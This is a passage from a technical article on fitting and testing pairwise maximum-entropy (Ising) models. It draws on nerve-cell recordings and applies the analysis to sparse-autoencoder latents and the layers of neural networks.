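Pseudolikelihood fits the model by logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The analyst runs one regression per unit and reads the couplings off the weights. The regressions for units i and j give slightly different values for their coupling, so analysts usually average the two. The computing time grows as a power of the number of units, whereas the time for an exact fit grows exponentially. *Inverse statistical problems* compared methods on samples from fully connected Ising models with known couplings. With 64 units, pseudolikelihood recovered the couplings better than the other approximate methods at every coupling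 strength, and in smaller systems it did as well as exact fitting.

A cruder approximation, called naive mean-field, sets each coupling to minus the corresponding entry of the inverse covariance matrix. The same formula gives the couplings of a Gaussian, as *Inverse Ising techniques to infer underlying mechanisms from data* (2020) notes. In the worked example, it gives a coupling of 0.222 instead of 0.212. According to *Adaptive cluster expansion for the inverse Ising problem* (2011), the approximation suits dense networks of weak couplings but fails for sparse networks of strong ones.

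Exact fitting is practical for about 20 units, Monte Carlo fitting for dozens to perhaps a hundred, and pseudolikelihood for larger groups. The amount of data also limits group size. A thousand units have 499,500 couplings, so a fit to 100,000 inputs has more couplings than inputs and depends heavily on the regularisation. Pseudolikelihood avoids Monte Carlo sampling at every step of the fit, but most tests of the fitted model still need samples, so the analyst samples once afterwards.

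### When the data contain triplet terms

The fit still returns couplings when the data have interactions that the model lacks, and those couplings partly reflect the missing interactions. Suppose units 1 and 2 have no pair coupling in the ±1 coding, but a triplet term of strength 0.5 links them to unit 3, which is active on 95% of inputs. The effective coupling between units 1 and 2 is then +0.5 when unit 3 is active and −0.5 when it is inactive. The pairwise fit gives them a constant coupling of 0.44, which is close to the correct value on most inputs but has the wrong sign on the other 5%. The fitted parameters do not show which inputs those are.

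*Reconstruction of Pairwise Interactions Using Energy-Based Models* (Feinauer and Lucibello, 2020) measured this effect on synthetic data. The study generated states from models with random pair couplings and as many random triplet terms as there were units, then tried to recover the pair couplings. The error of a purely pairwise fit grew with the strength of the triplet terms. Adding a small neural network to the exponent and training it together with the couplings by pseudolikelihood reduced the error substantially. With 64 units, the combined model also recovered the stronger triplet terms and gave values near zero for triplets absent from the generator, though it underestimated some weak ones. The improvement was smaller when the generator included interactions of up to ten units.

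Feinauer and Lucibello also note that pseudolikelihood and full likelihood can give different couplings when the data come from outside the pairwise family. With three binary units the two methods always agree, because each regression has only two predictors and the pairwise model reproduces the joint distribution of any two units exactly. With four or more units, each regression has at least three predictors, and the pairwise model can get their joint distribution wrong. An analyst who used pseudolikelihood should therefore check that the fitted model reproduces the measured pair averages before attributing a failed prediction to higher-order structure.

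### Tests of the fitted model

A pairwise model can fail because it has too many parameters for the data or because it lacks interactions that the data contain. Held-out likelihood can test for both. To detect overfitting, the analyst fits the model to part of the data and compares its average log-likelihood there with its average on the rest. Chen and colleagues fitted on five sixths of their recording and found no difference beyond the error bars for groups of up to 50 cells. This shows that the fitted model generalises, but a model with no couplings would also pass this test.

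One can test for missing interactions by comparing the pairwise model with a model that includes them, using the same held-out inputs. Subtracting one model's average code length from the other's cancels the unknown true entropy, which both include. In the worked example, a model with the correct triplet term would need 0.052 fewer bits per input than the pairwise model. On 10,000 independent held-out inputs, the standard error of that difference is about 0.004 bits, so the comparison would easily detect the triplet term. The comparison requires Z for both models, which is hard to compute for large groups.

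A version of this test based on pseudolikelihood works for large groups. If the pairwise model is exact, the logistic formula above gives the best possible prediction of any unit from the others. An analyst can therefore train a more flexible predictor, such as a small neural network, on the same task. If it clearly outperforms a well-fitted logistic regression on held-out inputs, the units have higher-order interactions. If it does no better, the result is less informative, because the flexible predictor may have failed to learn a rule that exists. Feinauer and Lucibello note that parity is among the hardest functions to learn from data.

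Another test is whether the model predicts statistics that weren't used to fit it. Chen and colleagues ran a long simulation of their fitted model and analysed its samples exactly as they analysed the recording. For 50 cells, the model's errors on the triplet correlations stayed within 1.5 times the measurement error. The comparison with measurement error is needed because 50 cells form 19,600 triplets, and the predictions for about 980 of them will be off by more than two standard errors through chance alone.

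Triplet averages don't directly test for structure in larger groups. If four units take values of ±1 and their product is always +1, but the units are otherwise random, every single, pair and triplet average is zero, and a pairwise model predicts all of them correctly. The distribution of K, the number of units active at once, can reveal this kind of rule because it depends on correlations of every order. For these four units K is always even, whereas the pairwise model predicts an odd number half of the time. In a layer of 50 units, however, the activity of the other 46 would hide the pattern. The distribution of K is better at detecting effects that many units share, such as silence across the whole group. In the 40 retinal cells, the pairwise model predicted complete silence with a probability of 0.502, while the measured probability was 0.550.

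Chen and colleagues also checked the predictions for single cells. For each cell and moment they computed the combined influence of the other cells, grouped moments with similar influence, and compared the predicted and observed probabilities of each state. The probabilities agreed except at extreme values, which were rare in the data. But the pairwise model of the parity units would also pass this check, because it always predicts a probability of one half and each unit is active half of the time.

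### Too many states and too few inputs

The pairwise share is the most direct measure of adequacy, but computing it requires the entropy of the true distribution, which is hard to estimate from a sample. Twenty binary units have 1,048,576 possible states. If the units are independent and each is active on half of the inputs, the entropy is 20 bits. A sample of 100,000 inputs would contain about 95,000 different states, so more than 90% of the possible states would be missing from it.

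The naive estimate of entropy treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. In this example it gives about 16.5 bits. With 100,000 inputs it cannot exceed 16.6 bits, which it reaches when every input produces a different state. The single-unit entropies are easy to estimate and still add up to 20 bits, so the estimated multi-information is about 3.5 bits, although the true value is zero. The pairwise model explains almost none of those 3.5 bits, so the pairwise share is close to zero, and an analyst could mistake independent units for a system with almost purely higher-order dependence.

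A standard correction adds (m − 1)/(2M ln 2) bits, where m is the number of states observed and M is the number of inputs. *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) gives this formula and warns that m may be too low in small samples because some states are missed. In the example, the correction adds 0.7 bits, but the estimate is still 2.8 bits too low.

Smaller groups are much safer, though the bias still makes higher-order structure look larger than it is. Macke, Murray and Latham show in *Estimation Bias in Maximum Entropy Models* that the entropy of a fitted pairwise model is also too low. If such a model describes the data well, the bias in bits is the number of parameters divided by 2 ln 2 times the number of observations. Ten units have 55 pairwise parameters but 1,023 free state probabilities, so the full entropy is biased far more than the pairwise one. With 10,000 independent inputs,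 the two biases differ by about 0.07 bits. If the true multi-information is 0.5 bits and entirely pairwise, the measured pairwise share would be about 88% instead of 100%. *How biased are maximum entropy models?*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that the pairwise entropy can have a much larger bias when the true distribution is not pairwise.

When units are seldom active, limited sampling is a smaller problem than the number of possible states implies. Twenty independent units that are each active on 2% of inputs have an entropy of only 2.8 bits, and all of them are silent on two thirds of inputs. A sample of 100,000 inputs would contain fewer than a thousand of the million possible states, but the naive entropy estimate would be too low by only about 0.01 bits.

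More sophisticated entropy estimators use how often states repeat. *Nonparametric Maximum Entropy Estimation on Information Diagrams* (2016) cites a method that can work with roughly 2^(H/2) samples for an entropy of H bits, or about a thousand for 20 bits. Such methods need either favourable data or assumptions about unobserved states. Grassberger notes in *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings* that estimators with arbitrarily small bias can have very large statistical errors. *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (2021) warns that an estimator with unjustified prior assumptions can mislead even when its bias and variance both look small.

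Estimates of interaction coefficients can be undefined, which is a worse problem than bias. The formula for θ₁₂₃ uses the logarithms of all eight state probabilities, so it fails when any state is missing from the data, because zero has no logarithm. Adding a small artificial count to every state makes the result finite but partly arbitrary. If the state with all three units active never appears and the other seven states are common, adding 0.5 to every count gives a θ₁₂₃ about 3.9 higher than adding 0.01 does. This difference is larger than the entire coefficient in the worked example.

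The best protection is to run the whole analysis on data known to be pairwise. The analyst draws as many samples from the fitted model as there are independent inputs, then refits the model and computes the same statistics with the same corrections. Repeating this about a hundred times shows how much higher-order structure the procedure finds when there is none. For the 20 independent units, the result would be about 3.5 bits every time, so the same figure in the real data is not evidence of higher-order structure. The number of samples has to match the number of independent inputs because a control with 189,950 independent samples would have made the retinal recording look more precise than it was.

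### The matched-Gaussian test

For continuous activations, the fit itself is simple because the Gaussian needs only the measured mean and covariance. The analyst draws synthetic activations as

x = μ + Lz

where μ is the mean, z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and L is a matrix chosen so that L times its transpose equals the covariance. These matched-Gaussian activations go through the same analysis as the real ones. Means and covariances can't explain a difference in the results, apart from sampling error, because they are the same in both sets.

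The synthetic activations can also replace real ones inside the network, to test whether the structure missing from the pairwise model affects what the later layers compute. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took an activation from near the start of the network and moved it in 100 small steps towards a target, recording how far the activations after the final layer had shifted. The target was either another real activation or a draw from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of 32,000 real ones. Both kinds of target were about equally far away. The final-layer activations changed most steeply at step 41 on average for real targets and at step 52 for Gaussian ones. The network therefore responds to something that means and covariances don't capture.

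A misfit doesn't necessarily involve interactions among three or more units, since non-Gaussian single units or pairs are enough to cause one, as explained in the previous section. To control for single units, we can replace each unit's Gaussian values with its real values in the same rank order, so that the largest synthetic value becomes the largest real one, and so on. Each unit then has its real distribution, but the covariances shift slightly and need readjusting. Any remaining difference between the synthetic and real data can't come from single units, but it could still come from pairs.

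A more serious weakness is that activations can fail the test because the inputs come from different classes, even when the activations within each class are Gaussian. Suppose that along one direction in activation space, half of the activations come from a class centred at −3 and half from a class centred at +3, each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled activations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. A Gaussian with that mean and variance puts 25% of its draws within 1 of zero, but only 2% of the pooled activations lie there, so they fail the test.

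The pooled activations aren't Gaussian, so the model does fail, but the only reason may be that the inputs come from different classes. To check, the analyst can fit a separate mean and covariance to each class, draw synthetic activations from the classes in their true proportions, and repeat the comparison. If the synthetic activations now match the real ones, the mixture of classes explains the original difference.

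This control works well for an image classifier with ten labelled categories. Text has no agreed list of classes, and dividing the inputs more finely leaves fewer inputs for estimating each covariance matrix. GPT-2 small represents each position with 768 numbers, so its covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. If a class has fewer than 769 inputs, its estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in at least one direction.

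## Why pairwise models fit many recordings of nerve cells, and where they fail

Nerve cells communicate with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Researchers turn a recording into binary data by cutting time into short bins and counting a cell as active in a bin if it spiked at least once. Each bin gives one row of data, as each input does for an artificial network.

In their 2006 experiment, Schneidman and colleagues showed natural movies to a salamander retina and recorded 40 ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond bins. Each cell produced between 0.3 and 4.5 spikes per second. Correlations between pairs were weak, with 90% of the coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Treating the cells as independent was accurate to within a few percent for most pairs, but it failed badly for the whole population. Ten of the 40 cells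 spiked in the same bin several times a minute, whereas independent cells would do so about once in three weeks. Assuming independence also overestimated how often some patterns occurred. In one group of ten cells, a pattern with two active cells should have appeared every three seconds, but it appeared three times in an hour.

They then fitted the pairwise model to 250 groups of ten cells. In one group they examined closely, the model predicted the rates of common patterns to within 10%. It would typically take thousands of independent samples to distinguish the pairwise model from the data, about a hundred times as many as to distinguish the independent model from the data. The pairwise share stayed near 90% with other movies, other bin sizes and a guinea pig retina, and was similar for cortical cells grown in a dish. The share was higher in groups with more multi-information, so the 90%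 figure isn't due to groups with hardly any dependence to explain.

The cells might be correlated only because they all respond to the same movie. The study tested this with a model in which each cell responds to the movie independently and has its own spike rate at every moment. For ten cells, this model has about 10,000 parameters, compared with 55 for the pairwise model, but it still captured less of the multi-information in 232 of the 250 groups.

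The recording was too short to measure the pairwise share for all 40 cells together, so *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* tested individual predictions of the pairwise model instead. About a third of the 9,880 triplets of cells had third cumulants clearly different from zero. The model reproduced the overall trend of these cumulants but overestimated the large ones by about 7%.

The pairwise model failed more clearly at predicting complete silence. It predicted that all 40 cells would be silent in 50% of bins, but they were silent in 55%. Cells were active in about 2.4% of bins on average, so 40 independent cells would all be silent in about 38% of bins. The pairwise model therefore accounted for roughly 70% of the excess silence. For a group of 20 cells, it predicted silence in 59.9% of bins, and the measured figure was 62.1%. The study fitted that smaller model exactly,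 so errors in the fitting method can't explain the difference. The gap was roughly twice as large for 40 cells as for 20. Two group sizes can't establish a trend, but a good fit to a few cells may not carry over to a larger population.

### Why rare activity favours a pairwise fit

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, argue that we can often learn very little from a good pairwise fit. Let r be the average probability that a cell is active in a time bin. If the N recorded cells are few and rarely active, so that Nr is well below 1, most bins have no active cells, some have one, fewer have two, and very few have three. A pairwise model matches how often each cell and each pair is active, so its errors begin with the rare bins that have three active cells.

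The number of pairs grows as N(N−1), and a given pair is active together with a probability of order r². For triplets, the corresponding quantities are N(N−1)(N−2) and r³. To leading order, the divergences of the true distribution P from the independent model P₁ and the pairwise model P₂ are therefore

D(P‖P₁) ≈ g_ind N(N−1)r²

D(P‖P₂) ≈ g_pair N(N−1)(N−2)r³

The factors g_ind and g_pair depend on how strong the correlations are, measured relative to chance. Dividing the second line by the first gives the fraction of the multi-information that the pairwise model misses:

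1 − pairwise share ≈ (g_pair / g_ind)(N−2)r

So even a system with substantial triplet interactions will look pairwise if the group is small enough and its cells are active rarely enough. The missed fraction rises with N at first, but this rise does not show whether the fraction will later level off or keep growing. Roudi and colleagues place the crossover at N = 1/r and recommend testing groups well above that size before drawing conclusions about a whole population.

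They checked the formulas on simulated populations of 15 cells with random pair and triplet terms, leaving five cells out of each analysis. The formulas agreed with the exact results for groups of up to ten cells when the average activity was 0.024, and up to seven cells when it was 0.029. At 0.037, the agreement was poor at every group size. The approximation therefore works only when Nr is quite small, and how small depends on the correlations.

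They estimated that Nr was about 0.35 in the original retinal groups and between 0.06 and 0.4 in two studies of cortical cells. Shorter time bins reduce r, which makes any recording look more pairwise. But activity in neighbouring bins then becomes strongly correlated, and the model does not include those correlations. In one of the cortical studies, the pairwise model typically missed less than 10% of the dependence within a bin but described the sequence of bins poorly.

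Roudi and colleagues do not think this objection applies to every success of pairwise models. In a study of the primate retina, a model with couplings only between adjacent cells fitted well. The relevant quantity there is the number of neighbours times r, which stays the same as the population grows. Pairwise models of protein sequences are another exception. At most positions, no single amino acid dominates, so departures from the most common one are not rare, and a good pairwise fit is not automatic.

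*Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* disputes that the retinal data are in the low-activity regime. In that regime, each coupling can be calculated from the activity of its two cells alone. In the 0/1 coding, it is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the two cells are active together to how often they would be by chance. For ten retinal cells, a model with couplings calculated this way had about a hundred times the error of the properly fitted model. The fitted couplings therefore also depended on the other cells in the group.

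The two positions can be reconciled. Two cells that are each active in 2.4% of bins and have a correlation coefficient of 0.1 are active together about five times as often as chance predicts. Roudi and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation fails in smaller groups when correlations are strong relative to chance. Its failure is good evidence that the ten-cell result was not guaranteed, but it does not show that the fit would hold for hundreds of cells. At an activity of 2.4%, the crossover is at about 42 cells, so even the 40-cell recording only just reaches it. The retinal study says that larger groups need new data.

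### The same arithmetic for sparse latents

None of these studies analysed SAE latents, so the following is an inference from the mathematics. If ten latents are each active on 0.2% of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), then (N−2)r is 0.016. The pairwise model will then capture around 98% of the multi-information, unless the triplet structure is unusually strong compared with the pair structure. A high pairwise share for such a group is therefore weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

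At this activity rate, the crossover comes at 500 latents. A dictionary with 64 latents active on each token has Nr = 64, which is far outside the low-activity regime, so the argument doesn't establish whether a pairwise model will fit well or badly.

Other things being equal, a group of ten latents from a sparser dictionary will have a higher pairwise share because its latents are active less often. An analyst comparing how much higher-order structure two dictionaries have removed should therefore use groups with similar activity rates.

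The guarantee can also fail in a small group of rare latents. The factors g_ind and g_pair are constant only if correlations relative to chance stay moderate as activity falls. Roudi and colleagues analyze the case where these correlations grow as units become active less often, and find that lower activity no longer improves the fit.

For example, suppose three latents are only ever active exactly two at a time, and each pair is active on 0.1% of tokens. Each latent is then active on 0.2% of tokens, and any two coincide 250 times as often as they would by chance. Here (N−2)r is only 0.002, yet the pairwise model misses 42% of the multi-information. To match the pair averages, the model assigns a probability of about 0.09% to all three latents being active together, which never happens in the data. Making the same pattern ten times rarer only reduces the missed fraction to 39%.

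Latents that divide one concept among themselves are inactive almost everywhere but follow a strict rule when the concept appears, so a pairwise model could plausibly fit them poorly. Low activity alone is therefore not enough to predict a good fit, and the analyst also has to check how much more often the latents are active together than chance would predict.

### Dense interactions that reduce to pairs

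Low activity can make a pairwise model fit well, but so can strong, overlapping higher-order interactions, as Merchan and Nemenman (2015) found in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*. Their simplest example uses the exclusive OR, the purely third-order gate from the first section. Units 1 and 2 are random, and unit 3 is their exclusive OR. Unit 4 is the exclusive OR of units 2 and 3, so it always equals unit 1. Unit 5 is the exclusive OR of units 2 and 4, so it always equals unit 3.

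Each rule used to build this network involves three units, but two of the rules have the same effect as setting two units equal. Pairs therefore account for 2 of the 3 bits of multi-information. Each further unit that combines two existing units that are not copies of each other also becomes a copy of an existing unit. If the network grew to 12 units this way, the pairwise model would capture 9 of 10 bits.

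Real systems are noisier, so Merchan and Nemenman also simulated about 800 random networks with only three-way terms in the exponent, and more than 4,000 with only four-way terms. Each network had 1 to 250 of these terms and up to 22 units, few enough to sum over every state. The average strength of the terms varied tenfold across networks. They fitted a pairwise model exactly to each network and measured how many bits per unit the model missed.

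The pairwise error depended mainly on the network's entropy. Near the maximum of 1 bit per unit, almost every state is possible and the units have little dependence for a pairwise model to miss. As the entropy fell, the error rose to a peak of 0.25 to 0.3 bits per unit at an entropy of 0.5 to 0.6 bits per unit. It then dropped quickly, and at an entropy of 0.25 bits per unit the error was about 0.07 bits per unit for three-way networks and 0.04 for four-way ones.

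In the four-way networks, every unit is active half of the time, so the multi-information per unit is 1 bit minus the entropy per unit. When the entropy is 0.25 bits per unit, the pairwise model captures about 95% of the multi-information. At the peak, the multi-information is 0.4 to 0.5 bits per unit, and the model misses at least half of it. Merchan and Nemenman consider the fit quite good even at the peak, but the share captured there suggests a less favourable view.

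The table shows what changes as the entropy falls across three of their four-way networks, each with 21 units. The shares in the last column are calculated from the published entropies and errors.

| Entropy of the whole network (bits) | How the units group together | Missed by the pairwise model (bits per unit) | Pairwise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | many small, indistinct clusters | 0.16 | 78% |
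| 3.9 | four clusters, with some correlation between them | 0.032 | 96% |
| 2.05 | two nearly independent clusters | 0.00008 | over 99.9% |

Within a tight cluster, each unit's state determines the states of the others. A pairwise model can describe this by picking one unit as a representative and coupling every other member to it. The clusters form because many four-way terms contain the same two units. Together, the terms containing units i and j contribute

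sᵢsⱼ · Σ K sₖsₗ

where K is the strength of each term and the sum runs over the other two units in it. If the sum keeps roughly the same value across the states that the network usually visits, it acts like an ordinary coupling between i and j.

This mechanism differs from the low-activity argument because the likely states in these networks were not small variations on one dominant state. None of the interactions in these simulations were pairwise, so a good pairwise fit does not show that the interactions behind the data were pairwise.

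Merchan and Nemenman stress that pairwise sufficiency is "not generic" even in their own model. It requires low entropy, and at a given entropy it is more likely when interactions are dense and strong. They hypothesize that evolution may push biological networks towards this condition by adding constraints until few states remain, but they are unsure whether the mechanism explains any real recording. Retinal cells have much lower entropy per unit than the simulated networks, and their correlations rarely exceed 0.2, so they do not form the tight clusters seen in the simulations.

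### Cells outside the recording

The 40 retinal cells came from a patch of about 200. Leaving a cell out of the analysis can create triplet interactions among the cells it was coupled to, even if every coupling in the full system is pairwise. The pairwise model's good fit to the 40 cells is therefore surprising.

*Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* suggests that pairwise models fit because the cells are rarely active. Mathematically removing one cell from a pairwise model creates higher-order terms among the remaining cells. These terms are proportional to 1 − ω², where ω is close to the removed cell's average activity in the ±1 coding. The factor is 1 for a cell active half of the time and about 0.09 for a cell active in 2.4% of bins.

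To test the calculation, the study chose 100 random groups of ten cells from a group of 20 and removed the other ten cells one at a time. The resulting triplet couplings were typically about ten times smaller than the pair couplings. Ignoring the triplet couplings changed the predicted distribution so little that it would take well over a thousand samples to detect the difference. Merchan and Nemenman suggest more generally that observing only a few units of a large system may weaken the higher-order interactions among those units.

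The calculation behind this protection assumes that the missing cells are rarely active and that their couplings are moderate and mostly pairwise. A missing signal that drives many cells at once may not meet these assumptions. By the same reasoning, leaving out artificial neurons that are active on half of the inputs could have a larger effect than leaving out rarely active latents, though none of these studies tested this.

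A recording from human cortex suggests that missing cells can distort results. In *Ensemble inhibition and excitation in the human cortex*, Zanoci, Dehghani and Tegmark (2019) distinguished excitatory cells, which make other cells more likely to spike, from inhibitory cells, which make them less likely to. When they ignored the influence of the inhibitory cells, they greatly overestimated how often the excitatory cells were active together.

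### Small circuits that break the pairwise fit

Barreiro and colleagues asked which circuits a pairwise model would fail to describe. In their basic circuit, each of three cells receives its own input plus one shared by all three, and spikes if the sum exceeds a threshold. They searched the full range of activity rates, so the results do not depend on cells being rarely active.

The shape of the input distribution had the largest effect on how well the pairwise model fit. With single-peaked inputs, the model was off by at most 0.004 bits for Gaussian inputs, 0.015 for skewed ones and 0.019 for uniform ones. With inputs that switched between two values, it was off by up to 0.091 bits. For comparison, it is off by 1 bit for parity among three cells.

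The reason follows from the condition given earlier for three interchangeable units, p₃/p₀ = (p₂/p₁)³, where p_k is the probability of one particular state with k active cells. Suppose a cell spikes only when the shared input and its own input are both on. If one or two cells spike, the shared input must have been on, so p₂/p₁ depends only on the cells' own inputs. Changing how often the shared input is on changes p₃/p₀ but not p₂/p₁, so for given individual inputs the two sides of the condition usually differ.

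The pairwise model did even worse on a circuit with three on-off inputs, each going to a different pair of cells. A cell in this circuit spikes only if both of its inputs are on. If two cells spike, all three inputs must be on, so the third cell spikes too, and exactly two cells can never be active together. When each input is on half of the time, the pairwise model gives those impossible states a total probability of 13% and misses 0.25 of the 0.43 bits of multi-information. For some other input rates, it missed more than 0.5 bits. The wiring would be a poor guide to the order of the interactions here, because each input reaches only two cells but the cells have a three-way interaction.

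Connections between the cells had a smaller effect. When a spike in one cell could trigger spikes in the others, the pairwise model's largest errors for single-peaked inputs shared by all three cells grew roughly three- to fivefold. Connections of intermediate strength usually had the greatest effect. Very strong connections make all three cells spike together or not at all, and a pairwise model describes this exactly.

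Barreiro and colleagues then simulated a type of primate retinal cell, using a model based on intracellular recordings. Under constant light, the pairwise model's error for three cells was only 0.00003 bits. The retina smooths its input over time, so even light that flickers rapidly between two levels can reach the spiking mechanism as a single-peaked signal. This smoothing and the weak connections between the cells explain why pairwise models succeed in this part of the retina, without assuming that activity is rare. The explanation is specific to this circuitry, so a system that passes on two-level signals without smoothing them could behave quite differently.

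### Larger groups and closer cells

The human recording of Zanoci and colleagues included 92 cells from the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, during wakefulness, light sleep and deep sleep. With 50-millisecond bins, the pairwise share was about 80% to 95%, depending on the sleep state and the type of cell. In the waking data, 65 cells each spiked in less than 3% of bins, and the other 27 were more active. Nr, the average number of cells that spike in a bin, was therefore at least about 0.8, which is too high for low activity alone to guarantee such a large pairwise share.

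The estimate is still less certain than the one for ten retinal cells, because Zanoci and colleagues had about 235,000 time bins for 5 × 10²⁷ possible states. Their low-bias entropy estimator can't fully remove the sampling problem described in the previous section.

They also found that repeated fits gave somewhat different fields and couplings, especially when they included the less active cells. They attribute this to multiple local optima, but a nearly flat peak combined with sampling noise seems a more likely cause, because the exact likelihood has only one peak, as the previous section explained. Either way, a model can predict a population's activity well even when the couplings of its rarely active cells are uncertain. The same problem could affect a map of couplings between sparse latents.

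Pairwise models fail more clearly on other recordings. Zanoci and colleagues cite work in which the models succeed for cells that are far apart but fit local clusters poorly. Barreiro and colleagues mention failures for triplets of nearby cells, and for populations of about 100 cells responding to natural stimuli. These failures are compatible with the accurate triplet predictions mentioned in the first section, because triplet averages aren't a direct test for structure in larger groups.

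The failures of pairwise models among nearby cells matter for how an analyst chooses groups of latents. Randomly chosen latents will mostly be unrelated, much like distant cells. A fairer test for higher-order structure would include groups of latents that respond to closely related content, since these seem more likely to share a rule that a pairwise model can't capture. This is an analogy with nerve cells and would need testing on actual latents.

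When a pairwise model fails mainly on the number of cells active at once, a K-pairwise model can correct this with far fewer parameters than a full set of triplet terms. It adds one term to the exponent, V(K), which depends only on K, the number of active cells. The analyst adjusts V until the model reproduces the whole distribution of K. For N cells, this adds N − 2 independent parameters, because the single and pair averages already fix the mean of K and the mean of K². For the 40 retinal cells, that means 38 additional parameters instead of 9,880 triplet coefficients.

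Such a model would match the measured probability of silence by construction. It includes interactions of many orders, but they treat all cells alike. If three particular cells among the 40 followed their own parity rule, V(K) could not represent that rule.

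## How a network's layers create and suppress higher-order structure

Researchers who record nerve cells rarely know the wiring, so they have to infer the order of the interactions from data. In an artificial network we know every weight, so we can calculate how a distribution changes as it passes through the layers. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) does this by tracking cumulants, joint statistics that are zero above order two for a Gaussian.

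A layer first turns the previous layer's activations y into weighted sums z = Wy + b, called pre-activations, where W is the weight matrix and b is a list of constants. It then applies an activation function φ to each pre-activation separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

### What each step does to the cumulants

The weights keep the orders apart. If y has mean μ and covariance matrix C, then z has

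mean Wμ + b and covariance WCWᵀ

Each third cumulant of z is likewise a sum of third cumulants of y, each multiplied by three weights. In general, each order-k cumulant of z is a sum of order-k cumulants of y, each multiplied by k weights. Cumulants of one order don't affect those of another, so z is Gaussian whenever y is.

The activation function mixes the orders. Fischer and colleagues show how with a very simple nonlinear function, φ(z) = z + az². If μᵢ is now the mean of pre-activation i and Cᵢᵢ its variance, the mean after the activation function is

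μᵢ + aμᵢ² + aCᵢᵢ

The variance now affects the average, so the two steps together can turn a dependence between units into a difference in means. Suppose two inputs have zero mean and unit variance, with a covariance of +0.8 for one class of images and −0.8 for another. The weighted sum (x₁ + x₂)/√2 has a variance of 1.8 for the first class and 0.2 for the second. With a = 0.5, the activation function's mean output is 0.9 for the first class and 0.1 for the second, although each input has the same mean in both classes.

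The new covariance depends on still higher orders. For two different units with zero-mean pre-activations, it is

Cᵢⱼ + 2a²Cᵢⱼ² + a(κᵢᵢⱼ + κᵢⱼⱼ) + a²κᵢᵢⱼⱼ

where κᵢᵢⱼ is the third cumulant in which unit i appears twice and unit j once. The order of a cumulant counts repeats, so two units can have third- and fourth-order cumulants. Nonzero means add further terms, but none above order four.

For example, let z₁ be a standard Gaussian and z₂ = (z₁² − 1)/√2. The second unit is a function of the first, but their covariance is zero. Their third cumulant κ₁₁₂ is √2 and their fourth cumulant κ₁₁₂₂ is 4. With a = 0.5, the covariance after the activation function is 0.71 + 1 = 1.71, a correlation of about 0.5. Replacing the pre-activations with a matched Gaussian would give no correlation.

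The activation function also creates higher-order cumulants where there were none. If three pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with unit variances and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, their third cumulant is zero. Applying the same function with a = 0.5 raises it to 0.875.

Whether such cumulants affect what a network learns depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Fischer and colleagues point out that the mean squared error depends only on the mean and variance of the outputs for each class. Under that loss, higher-order cumulants in an earlier layer matter only if later layers convert them into means or variances, and those in the final layer have no effect. Language model training usually uses cross-entropy instead, which depends on more than means and variances.

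### Interactions arise at a different step

In a network, higher-order cumulants and higher-order interactions have different origins. An activation function that always increases, such as tanh, only relabels each unit's values. If the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian, the log-probability of the activations contains only functions of single units and pairs. The activations can therefore have large third cumulants but no third-order interaction. The activation function also leaves the pairwise share unchanged, as long as the pairwise model matches the full distribution of each pair and not only the means and covariances.

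ReLU is different because it maps all negative values to zero, and this loss of information can create interactions, as thresholding does.

The weights can create interactions even though they keep the cumulants apart. Suppose the activations y are independent, and the log-probability of each is −y⁴ plus a constant. If the weight matrix is invertible, every y is a weighted sum of the pre-activations, so the log-probability of z contains terms such as

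−(v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃)⁴

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are entries of the inverse matrix. Expanding the bracket gives products such as z₁²z₂z₃, which tie three units together. The units had no interactions of any order before the weights mixed them. Gaussian activations are an exception because their log-probability contains only squares, and the square of a weighted sum produces nothing beyond pairs.

### Why wide layers look Gaussian

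A pre-activation is a sum over many units, and by the central limit theorem, sums of many independent terms approach a Gaussian. Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, describe the theorem as a rule for cumulants. Adding two independent copies of a variable and dividing by √2 leaves the variance unchanged and multiplies a cumulant of order k by 2^(1−k/2). Each round therefore multiplies the third cumulant by about 0.71 and the fourth by 0.5. After eight rounds, which combine 256 terms, the third cumulant is 1/16 of its original value and the fourth is 1/256.

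If a unit sums n independent activations with weights of size 1/√n, its cumulant of order k is a sum of n terms, each multiplied by the kth power of a weight. It therefore scales as n × n^(−k/2), or n^(1−k/2). In the first layer, n is the number of inputs, so the sum suppresses higher-order structure in the data less when there are fewer inputs.

Random weights suppress some cumulants further because the weights vary in sign, which makes many terms cancel. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, Alignment Research Center, 2026) proves bounds on the typical cumulants of pre-activations in networks with random weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network made only of layers like the ones described here. The table leaves out constant factors, so its last column shows only relative scale.

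| Cumulant of the pre-activations | Typical size at width n | At n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one unit | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two different units | 1/√n | 1/16 |
| Any third cumulant | 1/n | 1/256 |
| Fourth cumulant, two units appearing twice each | 1/n | 1/256 |
| Fourth cumulant, four different units | 1/n^(3/2) | 1/4,096 |

These bounds hold for networks of fixed depth with Gaussian inputs and polynomial activation functions. The fourth cumulants with repeated units are as large as the third cumulants, so a method that simply stops at a given order can discard terms as large as those it keeps.

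### A whole layer can stay far from Gaussian

In a wide random layer, a pairwise model captures nearly everything about small groups of units, but not necessarily about the layer as a whole, because the number of groups grows as the layer widens, even though the individual cumulants shrink.

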